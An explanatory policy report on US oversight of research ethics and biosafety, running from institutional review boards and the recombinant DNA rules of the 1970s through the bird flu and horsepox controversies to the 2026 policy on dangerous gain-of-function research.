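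Neither agency had measured how well boards protect people, which is hard partly because sponsors, researchers and institutions also affect what happens to volunteers. GAO suggested considering methods such as surveys of participants, audits of board meetings by members of other boards, and mock protocols with ethical problems for boards to find. Using mock protocols would make the 2009 undercover test routine. That would be a good start, though it would only measure whether boards notice problems on paper, and fewer people getting hurt would have to be measured separately.

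### What the agencies have done since

GAO made four recommendations and has followed up on them. One concerned measuring the boards' effectiveness. The two agencies consulted an advisory committee in 2023 and held a public meeting in October 2024, where experts discussed four approaches. HHS adopted none of them, but GAO closed the recommendation as implemented because it had asked the agencies to bring people together and to use new measures only "as appropriate."

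The FDA made more progress on inspections. A review it finished in May 2024 found that independent boards handled about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it chose to inspect. Visiting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as the agency was doing. It therefore decided to inspect independent boards at least once every five years, with no fixed schedule for the others. That is a sensible use of limited staff, since one visit to WCG or Advarra covers far more volunteers than a visit to a small hospital. By December 2025 the FDA was also doing remote assessments and exploring whether AI tools could help it do more inspections.

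OHRP, slowed by staff cuts, was still developing a better way to choose which boards to inspect and correcting its registration data.

In 2026 the government's main concern was speed. The FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed a single board for each multisite trial in the United States. Four years later, the HHS plan for faster trials still described the agency as "considering" such a rule. In the plan, HHS complains that some boards wait for the FDA's 30-day review period to end before they start their own review, and that dozens of hospitals may separately review the same protocol. In *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), the FDA announced a pilot program for faster first trials in people, which HHS wants to use to encourage earlier board review.

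A single-board rule would probably send even more work to the two largest firms, which have the most experience with such trials. The rule would save time, but if the chosen board missed a danger, no other board would be likely to catch it. Coast's failure is an argument for inspecting the large boards closely before such a rule takes effect.

### Why drug companies submit to review

A drug company submits to review chiefly because it cannot sell its product without the FDA's approval. To get that approval it must show the agency its trials, so a trial it conducted in secret is of little use to it. The government does not have to search private laboratories for unreviewed trials, because companies that hope to sell a drug bring their research to the regulator. A company that skips a few weeks of review also risks losing years of data.

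The FDA also has its own scientists, who can examine a drug's toxicity and refuse to let a trial begin. An ethics board supplements their work. When GAO's investigators lied about Adhesiabloc's clearance, they bypassed the FDA and left the decision to Coast, which lacked the agency's expertise and showed little curiosity.

To do the same in another industry, a government would first have to require a license for the product and make ethics review a condition of getting it. That requirement would still come too late if the danger arises long before anyone applies for the license, as when a virus escapes from a company that is still looking for a vaccine.

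## Recombinant DNA and review by biosafety committees

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. They usually put the combined molecule, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium, which copies the new gene every time it divides. A vat of these bacteria can make a human protein such as insulin.

Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), a species that also lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that a worker might swallow an altered strain, carry it home and infect people outside the laboratory. The work involved no volunteers, so an IRB had nothing to review. The NIH later required review by a different committee, the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which judges whether a laboratory can contain what it makes.

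### The moratorium and the 1976 guidelines

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a group of colleagues published a letter asking scientists to join a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, these were giving bacteria a type of drug resistance that their species did not already have, and attaching genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Doctors might be unable to treat a resistant strain, and some animal viruses cause tumors.

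Scientists, lawyers and journalists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California to work out what should follow the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments. The historian Scheffler (2025) points out in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that they concentrated on the conditions under which the research should go ahead, not on whether it should. Boston members of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, objected in an open letter that the public ought to have a say.

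The NIH issued its guidelines, based largely on the Asilomar discussions, on June 23, 1976. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), a national panel of mainly biomedical researchers, had drafted them. The RAC later debated proposed changes in public before the NIH director decided on them. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), a revision of the guidelines required a broader membership, so the RAC gained 14 members in December 1978, six of them non-biologists. Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) at the funded institutions oversaw the work locally.

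### A harmless gene and a monkey's DNA

The guidelines combined two kinds of protection. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff worked carefully, to P4, a sealed suite with airlocks and filtered air where workers showered before leaving. Biological containment meant using organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The lowest grade, EK1, was a standard laboratory strain of E. coli called K-12. For EK2, scientists had weakened the strain further, so that no more than one cell in 100 million should be able to maintain the new gene in conditions like those outside.

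The 1976 guidelines allowed biologists to work at P1 with EK1 when copying a gene from a harmless bacterium that already swaps genes with E. coli in nature, because an escaped cell would probably resemble something that already existed. For experiments that inserted random fragments of DNA from an adult monkey, which might contain a hidden virus able to infect people, they required either P4 with EK2, or P3 with a strain whose weakness researchers had confirmed in tests on living animals. They banned some experiments outright, such as copying the genes for the most potent toxins.

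The grading let most research continue with a modest burden and let the NIH adjust the requirements as evidence came in. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of all studies.

### Companies without NIH money

The guidelines did not bind privately funded companies. The government admitted in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* that no existing law let it force such companies to comply. To encourage compliance, the patent office would process a company's recombinant DNA applications faster if the company certified that it was following the guidelines, in whole or in part. Members of Congress proposed extending the guidelines to industry, but Congress passed no such law. The omission became more important as the industry grew. Scheffler reports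 that commercial work soon accounted for 95 percent or more of the use of recombinant DNA.

Companies could voluntarily register an IBC with the NIH and submit their plans for the RAC's approval, and many did. Several firms asked the committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to review their proposals before seeking public approval.

Companies had one reason to cooperate in that Congress could have revived its bills if the industry had looked reckless. Liability was probably another reason. If a company's bacteria made a neighbor ill, the company would have a much stronger defense in court if it had followed the federal guidelines.

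The best evidence concerns more practical motives. Biotechnology companies needed permits, sewers and fire protection, which all depended on local politics. When somebody accidentally set off a fire alarm at Biogen, an early gene-splicing company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the fire department would not go in because it feared what the laboratories contained. Landlords and lenders were nervous too. When a company called the Genetics Institute wanted to rent space from a Boston hospital, the hospital tried to calm the neighbors by promising to write the NIH guidelines into the lease.

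Registration was voluntary for private companies, and in 1987 GAO found that only about half of those doing recombinant DNA research had registered a committee. The registered companies typically followed the guidelines more closely than public institutions did, particularly on training staff, monitoring their health and requiring stricter containment. But companies that volunteer for supervision are probably the careful ones, so their record is little evidence of how the other half behaved.

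### How Cambridge bound private laboratories

In February 1976 Harvard, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, advertised in the classified pages of a local newspaper a public meeting about renovating some laboratory space. The university did not mention that it wanted a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists thought the plan was unsafe, and in June the Boston Phoenix ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard."

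The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem. At one of the hearings he called, he asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were being built in Brookline, the suburb where the dean lived. The dean conceded that he would sympathize with the mayor.

Vellucci's question turned a dispute about research policy into one about public health, and Massachusetts cities already had broad powers to remove causes of sickness. The city council stopped the work for three months and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians, neighborhood leaders and a former mayor. The board saw its members' independence as an advantage because none of them worried about universities losing grants or star researchers. It concluded that the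 research could go ahead under stricter conditions than the NIH's.

The council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. It differed from the NIH guidelines on several points:

| | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Researchers with NIH support | Anyone doing recombinant DNA experiments in the city |
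| Outside supervision | The NIH and its national committee | A city biohazards committee that reviewed every proposal and visited laboratories |
| Riskiest work allowed | P4 | P3 with EK2 |
| Penalty | Loss of NIH funding | $200 a day, and possible closure of the laboratory |

The monkey experiment was therefore illegal in Cambridge. Laboratories also had to put a city-approved community member on their own committee and report any unusual illness among their workers. Violators could be fined $200 a day or closed. Closure was the stronger deterrent for a well-funded company, which could have afforded the fine.

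David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained to the provost that the city's ordinance forbade work the NIH allowed. Some Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or in New York until their own laboratory was ready.

Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm, later sued over a Cambridge ban on storing and moving toxic chemicals that the Defense Department had hired it to study. The state's highest court upheld the ban in the mid-1980s, holding that federal law did not override stricter local health rules and that a town's health authorities had the final say on research that might harm its inhabitants.

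### Why Biogen wanted the rules back

Biogen was the first commercial biotechnology company to choose a site in Cambridge. Its 1980 letter to the city revealed that Cambridge had repealed its recombinant DNA ordinance by mistake in 1978 and had apparently not noticed. Harvard and MIT still had to follow the NIH guidelines because of their grants, but a company would have had no such rules to follow.

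Biogen chose to help the city rewrite the law, partly because it wanted to manufacture as well as do research. University laboratories usually grew less than 10 liters of bacteria at a time, while a small pilot plant needed at least ten times as much. Residents worried about the waste. Some sewer pipes near the site were wooden, more than a hundred years old, and known to leak into basements. Biogen promised to sterilize its waste before it reached the pipes.

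The company accepted inspections, health checks for workers and fees, but it refused to apply for a new permit every year. It did not want to spend millions of dollars on a plant that the council could close if its mood changed. The city agreed to a yearly inspection instead. In April 1981 the council passed the revised ordinance by eight votes to one, with Vellucci opposed. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that companies would have to help pay for a professional enforcement staff. Councilor Sandra Graham asked, "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?"

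The Genetics Institute learned the value of settled rules when it looked for a place to open its laboratory. It first tried Somerville, a neighbor of Cambridge that had no ordinance on recombinant DNA. Its founder, Mark Ptashne, offered to swallow anything the laboratory made, but this did not persuade the roughly 200 residents who came to a meeting. Officials refused a permit and seemed ready to ban the research. The company then went to Boston, waited while the city wrote an ordinance, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

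Scheffler argues that regulation helped the industry settle around Boston, since a firm with a permit could show lenders that local opposition was unlikely to stop it. Banks and landlords kept asking the city for proof of approval long after the public had lost interest. Lipson and Chalfen (2000), in *Local recombinant DNA ordinance*, counted more than 40 firms doing recombinant DNA work in Cambridge. By 2024, ninety communities in Greater Boston had their own rules, many modeled on Cambridge's. The industry's lobbying group had promoted that model, and preferred approval by a health board to approval at public hearings.

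This argument is persuasive, but it does not show that companies will accept strict rules everywhere. Biogen's scientific advisers told their European colleagues that the company had to be close to Harvard or MIT, which meant Cambridge. A town with nothing special to offer would have had much less bargaining power. In California, Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared regulation in other cities, and Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville instead of Berkeley. Even Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of Biogen, took important cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory because he expected Cambridge's rules to delay him.

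### Five gallons down the sink

On June 4, 1982, while Biogen was negotiating with the city of Cambridge over its pilot plant, a technician at the company's laboratory there poured five gallons of genetically engineered E. coli down a sink. Biogen assured residents that the organism was not dangerous, and its president took water samples from nearby sewers and answered hostile questions from officials. There is no record of anyone falling ill. Biogen opened the plant a year later.

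Universities broke the rules as well. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, realized they had copied the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that the RAC had provisionally approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. They made this mistake despite NIH guidelines, a national committee and a famous controversy over such research.

By the time of the Biogen spill, Cambridge had a financial interest in the industry it regulated. A state tax limit passed in 1980 had made the city keen to attract business. Before a vote on the Genetics Institute's new site, Vellucci privately told its chief executive that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the company there. He joked about Biogen's tax payments at the opening of its plant in 1983. A city can come to depend on the companies it inspects, though it may be a tougher regulator than a board paid by its clients.

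### Whether the system ever faced a real test

People who want to copy IBCs for other technologies, including AI, usually regard this history as a success. Biologists saw a possible danger before it had hurt anyone, stopped work voluntarily, began with strict rules and relaxed them as they learned more. An industry flourished alongside the rules. The National Academies quote an estimate that between 100,000 and a million recombinant DNA experiments had been done worldwide without, in one scientist's words, "a sniffle."

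Many scientists concluded from the lack of illness in recombinant DNA research that they had overreacted to imaginary risks. If they were right, the biology of E. coli did more to prevent illness than any committee did.

The numbers support this doubt. If 100,000 experiments produced no illness, the standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below about one in 33,000. But most of the experiments used K-12, which is poorly suited to life in the gut, and the guidelines made the most dangerous kinds rare or illegal. The figure also assumes that somebody would have connected a technician's upset stomach with her work. The record is therefore good evidence that typical recombinant DNA research was safe, but it gives little evidence that IBCs could contain something truly dangerous. At Biogen, which had agreed to sterilize its waste, one employee with a bucket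 was able to bypass the arrangement.

Asilomar's organizers also limited the agenda to accidental harm, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. Much of the public had other worries, and according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, many people saw recombinant DNA as the realization of older ideas about redesigning humanity. The Cambridge review board likewise ruled that the "philosophical issues" were outside its remit.

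The meeting's scope was kept narrow for good practical reasons. Participants could agree on whether an experiment needed a P3 or a P4 laboratory, but they would probably have agreed on nothing if they had also tried to settle the future of human genetics. But the narrow scope also meant that the new committees dealt only with containment, not with the misuse of published results.

The history shows that private companies will put up with inspectors, fees and delays if they need something in return, such as a building permit or a bank loan. Self-government by scientists explains less of this compliance than admirers of Asilomar suggest, because although scientists wrote the technical standards, an elected council had to make companies in Cambridge follow them.

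### The draft biosafety policy of 2026

The NIH guidelines have been revised many times and are still in force, but the agency now plans to replace them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on August 19, contains a draft policy that would cover "biohazards" in general. The current guidelines cover research based on the technique it uses, so they can apply to a harmless bacterium with a spliced gene but not to an unaltered deadly virus. The draft would cover biomedical laboratory research with a known or potential risk to human health if it involves natural agents that cause human disease, genetically modified cells or organisms, toxins, or prions (misfolded proteins that can cause brain disease). It leaves out genetically modified plants. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a separate White House policy from July 2026 that restricts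 dangerous gain-of-function research.

To offset the wider scope, the NIH would make review easier for low-risk work. At present a full IBC must decide, but under the changes one member or a small group could approve some kinds of project, such as work with well-understood cell lines or with natural agents in Risk Group 2, which seldom cause serious disease (NIH, 2026). The NIH would still have to approve a first request to relax containment for agents in the two most dangerous groups.

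Under the draft, institutions would no longer have to tell the NIH about minor accidents, such as a bite from a laboratory animal at the lower containment levels. But they would have to post every incident report on a public website, including those they do not send to the NIH. Outsiders now have to request such reports under the Freedom of Information Act. Public posting may be the most useful change in the draft, because it would let neighbors and journalists see accidents that a committee might prefer not to publicize, but it could also tempt laboratories to report less.

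The policy would apply to all covered research at any institution that receives any NIH money, whoever pays for the particular project. NIH's *Notice of National Biosafety Stewardship Month and Health and Safety Requirements* shows that the existing guidelines already treat recombinant DNA work this way, but the policy would extend the rule to many more kinds of experiment. A company with one small NIH grant would have to send all its work on dangerous natural viruses to an IBC, even if investors paid for nearly all of it. A competitor with no NIH grant could do the same experiments without IBC review, unless some other law applied. Some companies may turn down small grants to avoid the requirement.

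For laboratories without NIH money, the agency only invites suggestions on "strategies for encouraging voluntary compliance," which is roughly where it stood with companies in the 1970s. According to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026), representatives of the campaign group Biosafety Now met with the agency and asked for a policy that applies to everyone and for its rules to become law. That would need an act of Congress. ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, concentrated on the committees and asked that they have authority and funding comparable to those of IRBs.

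The comment period ended on October 19, and the NIH had not published a final version by early December 2026. The policy would take effect six months after publication.

Companies in Cambridge must already follow local rules, whether or not they receive grants. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Cambridge Biosafety Regulation* (2022) extends the city's controls beyond recombinant DNA to other dangerous agents. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), amendments to the NIH guidelines take effect locally if the health commissioner does not act on them within sixty days, but if the NIH abolishes the guidelines, the last version stays in force in the city. Cambridge will therefore have to decide whether the policy replacing the guidelines amends or abolishes them.

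## Bird flu, horsepox and the rules on dangerous pathogen research

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) judge whether a laboratory can contain what it makes, not whether others could misuse the published results. The question of misuse became urgent in September 2011, when Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had obtained a similar result.

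H5N1 had killed more than half the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Flu spreads among ferrets much as it does among humans. Both teams wanted to learn whether the virus could evolve to cause a pandemic, and which mutations health officials should watch for in infected birds. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape, or that somebody might use the papers to recreate it.

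### Who had approved the bird flu studies

Several bodies had approved the work before it began. The NIH paid for both projects after scientific reviewers had judged their merit. Wisconsin's IBC checked the containment of Kawaoka's viruses. The Dutch government licensed Fouchier's work on advice from its commission on genetic modification, and animal research committees approved the use of ferrets. Neither study had human volunteers, so neither needed an IRB. An IRB would have been little help anyway, because under its rules it should not count the long-range effects of new knowledge as a risk.

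No American rule yet required anyone to ask, before research began, whether the results could help somebody start an epidemic. The federal government first put that question to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in the autumn of 2011, when both teams had finished and had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The board is made up of outside scientists and security experts, and it can advise but not give orders. The viruses already existed by then, so the board could only discuss what the journals should print.

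In December 2011 the NSABB advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Scientists with a good reason would get those details privately. The journals held the papers back, and in January 2012 flu researchers began a voluntary pause of about a year in such experiments.

Officials could not find a workable way to share the missing details only with selected scientists. A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February favored publishing both papers in full. When the NSABB met again in March, its members had to choose between full publication and none, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). They had read revised manuscripts, and Fouchier had explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. The panel voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper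 and twelve to six to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared by the end of June.

One of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that result. The new information gave members a respectable reason to change their minds, but losing the middle option probably influenced them too. Suppressing a finished study is a drastic step and may not work if dozens of people have already read the manuscript.

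The Dutch government had more power than the NSABB. It treated Fouchier's manuscript as a sensitive export and told him he needed a license to send it to an American journal. He objected that this was censorship, but he applied in April 2012 and received the license within days. A Dutch court later upheld the requirement, and an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the requirement was lawful. The government could have refused permission regardless of who funded the research.

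### A company pays for horsepox

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans, who had recreated the horsepox virus from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Noyce and Evans worked at the University of Alberta in Canada. Lederman ran Tonix Pharmaceuticals, the New York company that paid for the work and hoped to turn the virus into a smallpox vaccine. The project reportedly cost about $100,000, which even a small company could afford.

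Horsepox is not known to cause serious illness in people, and it may be extinct in nature. The paper caused alarm because horsepox is closely related to smallpox, so a published account of how to rebuild it might help somebody rebuild the smallpox virus. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the live virus.

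The researchers approached their university and the Canadian authorities before starting, and in November 2016 Evans described the results to the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research. The committee's report of that meeting recorded the researchers' view that the regulators may not have fully appreciated the significance of synthesizing such a virus. If they were right, the people who wanted to do the experiment understood its danger better than the regulators did.

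American rules on dual-use research did not apply to the project, for three reasons. The rules then in force listed fifteen agents, including smallpox but not horsepox. They bound only institutions that received American federal money, and no such money had paid for this project. The work also took place in Canada. The rules would therefore not have covered the project even if horsepox had been on the list.

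*PLOS ONE*'s committee for papers with possible dual uses concluded that the benefits of publishing the paper outweighed the risks. Two other journals had already turned it down.

Evans and his colleagues argued that horsepox might make a safer vaccine than older ones, which occasionally cause dangerous inflammation of the heart. They also thought governments needed to know that destroying the last smallpox stocks would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone. Scientists had been building smaller viruses from synthetic DNA since 2002, so an expert would have expected the method to work.

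Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity specialist at George Mason University, disputed nearly all of this. He pointed out that a newer and milder smallpox vaccine already existed and that there was little demand for another. The CDC also held a natural sample of horsepox. The researchers replied that they could not have developed that sample commercially.

Koblentz's argument about need is more convincing. Being unable to sell a sample is a problem for a company, but it is a weak reason to publish a technique that could bring smallpox back. Evans is right that the warning to governments was useful, though a confidential briefing could have delivered much of it. A company that stood to profit from the vaccine, and researchers it was paying, decided that the vaccine was worth the risk. No public body had both the duty to question that judgment and the power to overrule it.

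### Five sets of rules in thirteen years

The bird flu dispute produced the first American policy of this kind in March 2012, and the government has rewritten its rules repeatedly since.

| Date | What the government did |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Told agencies to check the research they funded for seven kinds of risky experiment on fifteen agents |
| September 2014 | Told institutions with federal money to set up their own reviews of the same experiments |
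| October 2014 | Paused funding for work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| December 2017 | Ended the pause and gave an HHS panel the job of reviewing such projects before funding |
| May 2024 | Merged these policies and extended them to more agents, starting in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered a new policy |

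Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger ability. Much of it is harmless. One example is adapting flu strains to grow well in eggs so that manufacturers can make vaccines, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an account of official findings from early 2023 by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. The rules are meant for the few experiments that might make a microbe deadlier or more contagious.

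The 2014 pause stopped 21 publicly funded projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The HHS panel that followed saw very few projects. The NIH's infectious disease institute sent it three in the panel's first five years. The institute had to refer work if it could "reasonably anticipate" that the work would create a virus with pandemic potential, but experts told GAO that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipate". According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), the panel let almost all the projects go ahead unchanged.

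The panel also met in secret. The public did not know its members' names, and HHS refused GAO's repeated requests for them. The panel's chair said that NIH staff had received threats. The public learned only in February 2019, from a report in *Science*, that HHS had approved new bird flu work by Kawaoka and Fouchier in 2018.

A rule about anticipated results also does little when the result is unexpected. U.S. Right to Know reports that an experiment at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which the NIH helped to fund, produced a SARS-like virus that reached 10,000 times the viral load of the original. The experiment never went through the extra review because, the NIH explained, the result was unexpected. Scientists still dispute whether the Covid-19 virus came from a laboratory, and this experiment is not evidence that it did.

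The 2024 policy impressed some critics of the old system. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, gave it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in The New York Times, but he was disappointed that the government would not tell the public more about the risky projects. Universities worried about the workload, and COGR, an association of research institutions, warned of "substantial new burdens."

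Those burdens never arrived because President Trump signed the order replacing the policy on May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. The NIH then told researchers in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it was terminating or suspending projects under the order. The White House was supposed to produce the new policy that year but missed the deadline.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

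The White House approved the replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on July 20, 2026, and published it eight days later. The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for research in countries, or with foreign institutions, that the government considers a security concern.

An experiment counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of these seven outcomes:

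1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. weakening the immune response to it, or the protection from a vaccine
3. making it resist useful drugs or other treatments, or evade detection
4. making it more stable or more contagious, or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or rebuilding an eradicated or extinct agent

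The experiment must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences," such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a serious loss of agricultural trade. The definition includes harm from dangerous information, so reviewers have to consider misuse as well as escape. The first outcome also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses.

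Earlier policies relied on lists of agents. The new definition covers any microbe or biological toxin, so a university could no longer ignore horsepox on the grounds that it was not on a list.

### From the researcher's signature to the federal board

Suppose a biologist at an American university wants an NIH grant to study how a bat virus infects other animals. Before applying, she has to decide whether the project meets the policy's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research and confirm her answer in writing. If it does, she cannot get the grant. If it only might, the policy calls it "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and she can still apply.

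Her university then has to involve its institutional review entity, a new local committee with at least five members who understand the relevant science and must have no conflicts of interest in the work they review. The committee and the biologist write a first analysis of risks and benefits. If the NIH is seriously considering the project, they also write a full assessment and a plan for avoiding the prohibited outcomes. A designated university official certifies that the application is truthful.

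This committee resembles an IRB in size but is less independent of the applicant. An IRB must include an outsider, while universities are only encouraged to put local residents on these committees. The committee also helps write the assessment it is supposed to check.

The NIH reads the biologist's statement, looks for dangers that she missed, and sends the file to a single review body for the whole federal government. Its members are to include experts in microbiology, medicine, ethics, security and law enforcement, and the government must publish their names. The body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. In a declared health or agricultural emergency, or when the work is critical to national security, an agency can ask for the recommendation within 30 days.

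NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in The Wall Street Journal that agencies would no longer be able to grade their own work. That is partly true. The federal body is separate from any one agency, but the funding agencies set it up and could in principle ignore its recommendations. An agency that funded a project against the body's advice would find that decision hard to defend if the virus escaped.

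If the biologist gets her grant, the local committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan. If her virus unexpectedly becomes more contagious, she must stop at once and tell the NIH within 24 hours.

To catch researchers who wrongly declare their work safe, the policy requires agencies to examine declarations of safety and allows the federal body to audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of them each year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for new life science money for up to five years.

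Another penalty, under the False Claims Act, could matter more. Anyone who accepts a grant must agree that compliance is "material", a term from the Act, to the government's decision to pay. The Act allows the government to recover three times what it lost to a false claim, and a private person can sue on its behalf and keep a share. A technician who knows that her laboratory lied about an experiment would then have a legal route and a financial reason to expose it, both of which Peter Buxtun lacked during the years he spent writing letters about the Tuskegee study.

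### What private laboratories have to do

The policy treats the same experiment differently depending on who does it and who pays:

| Who does the work | Who pays | What the July 2026 policy asks |
|---|---|---|
| A university or company with federal life science money | The government | No dangerous gain-of-function research, and federal review of potential cases |
| The same university or company | A private sponsor | Identify such research and report it to its main federal funder once a year |
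| A company with no federal money | Its investors | Nothing compulsory, but "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent procedures |

A company in the bottom row that ignores the advice may find it harder to win federal grants and contracts later. That risk could influence a vaccine company that hopes to sell to the army, but it matters little to a firm that never intends to deal with the government.

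Under the rule in the middle row, a university must tell the government about a privately funded project that meets the definition. The policy encourages universities to have procedures for stopping such a project but does not clearly require them to stop it. Universities report only once a year, so a short project could end before any official hears of it. Agencies will also treat the reports as confidential business information where appropriate, so the laboratory's neighbors may never learn of them.

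The new policy covers many more experiments than the 2014 rules did, but it seems to require less when a private sponsor is paying. Under the 2014 rules, which covered only fifteen agents, an institution with federal money had to review privately funded experiments on those agents and make a plan to limit the risk.

The government admits in a footnote on the policy's first page that stopping this research at all American institutions would take "additional statutory action," meaning a new law. A working group of federal agencies is to explore how to manage the risks of private research. The 2025 order had already called for a strategy on work without federal funding, as the training company CITI Program notes.

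Private laboratories face some compulsory rules. The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess certain dangerous microbes and toxins, whoever funds the research. But it covers only the agents on a list, so it can miss a virus that nobody has made before. According to GAO, a privately funded laboratory told the CDC that it intended to combine the original SARS virus with the one that causes Covid-19, although no rule required it to tell anyone. The government added such hybrids to the list in 2021, after learning that somebody wanted to make one.

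GAO has recommended since 2009 that a single body oversee all high-containment laboratories, public and private. White House national security staff delayed their answer for years and then disagreed, according to U.S. Right to Know.

In 2023, Florida banned research likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Like the Cambridge ordinance on recombinant DNA, the ban covers private laboratories because it applies to anyone working there, regardless of who funds them. A company can still avoid the ban by moving to a state without one, such as Georgia.

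### Too vague, too strict or too weak

ASPR, the government's preparedness agency, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy replaces several "complex and subjective policies" with one clear standard. Lipsitch finds it unclear, and told Reardon (2026) in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies' implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive."

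He has a point, because much depends on how people interpret the phrase "significant negative societal consequences." Many ordinary experiments could produce one of the seven outcomes. A scientist who grows tuberculosis bacteria alongside a new antibiotic, to see whether they become resistant, risks the third. The danger depends on how likely the resistant bacteria are to escape, how fast they would spread, and whether other drugs would still work, and two sensible committees could disagree about each of these.

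The NIH's decisions so far have not reassured researchers. It suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of which concerned tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics. Others studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and used no live pathogens, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of the Science report.

Other scientists think the policy is too strict however it is worded. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that she thinks its purpose is to "put a chill" on infectious disease research generally. She points out that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. The American Society for Microbiology said shutting down such broad categories of work would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, said in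 CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) which gap another oversight committee would fill. Her question has a good answer for federally funded work, because the previous panel depended on agencies to send it projects and received three in five years. It is harder to answer for private work, which the new federal body will not review.

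The critics' strongest claim is that the banned research saves lives. For *High Risk Research* (2026), GAO reviewed the literature from 2019 to 2024 and interviewed eight experts. It found that research which makes potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous had taught scientists how such pathogens infect people and spread. But there was no broad agreement on how far this research had led directly to vaccines or treatments, including those for Covid-19. There was much more agreement about the risks. So the case for the most dangerous experiments is weaker than some virologists suggest, though knowledge can be useful long before it leads to a product. The ban's main drawback will be that it discourages harmless work.

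The policy could also be too weak on computer models. It lets researchers use software to design a dangerous virus if the work stays on the computer and involves no foreign institution of concern. The ban applies when a federally funded project includes plans to make the organism. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, as the headline of Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) suggests. But monitoring will not stop someone with private money from making what a federally funded colleague designed.

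### What the public is allowed to know

GAO's 2026 report was mainly about secrecy. GAO found that HHS agencies examine the risks of a pathogen and a proposed experiment, and can refuse to fund work that they cannot make safe enough. But the agencies do not consistently publish how they weigh risks against benefits, or how many projects involve the more dangerous pathogens. HHS reports the number of certain higher-risk projects to other parts of the government, so it has figures it could release.

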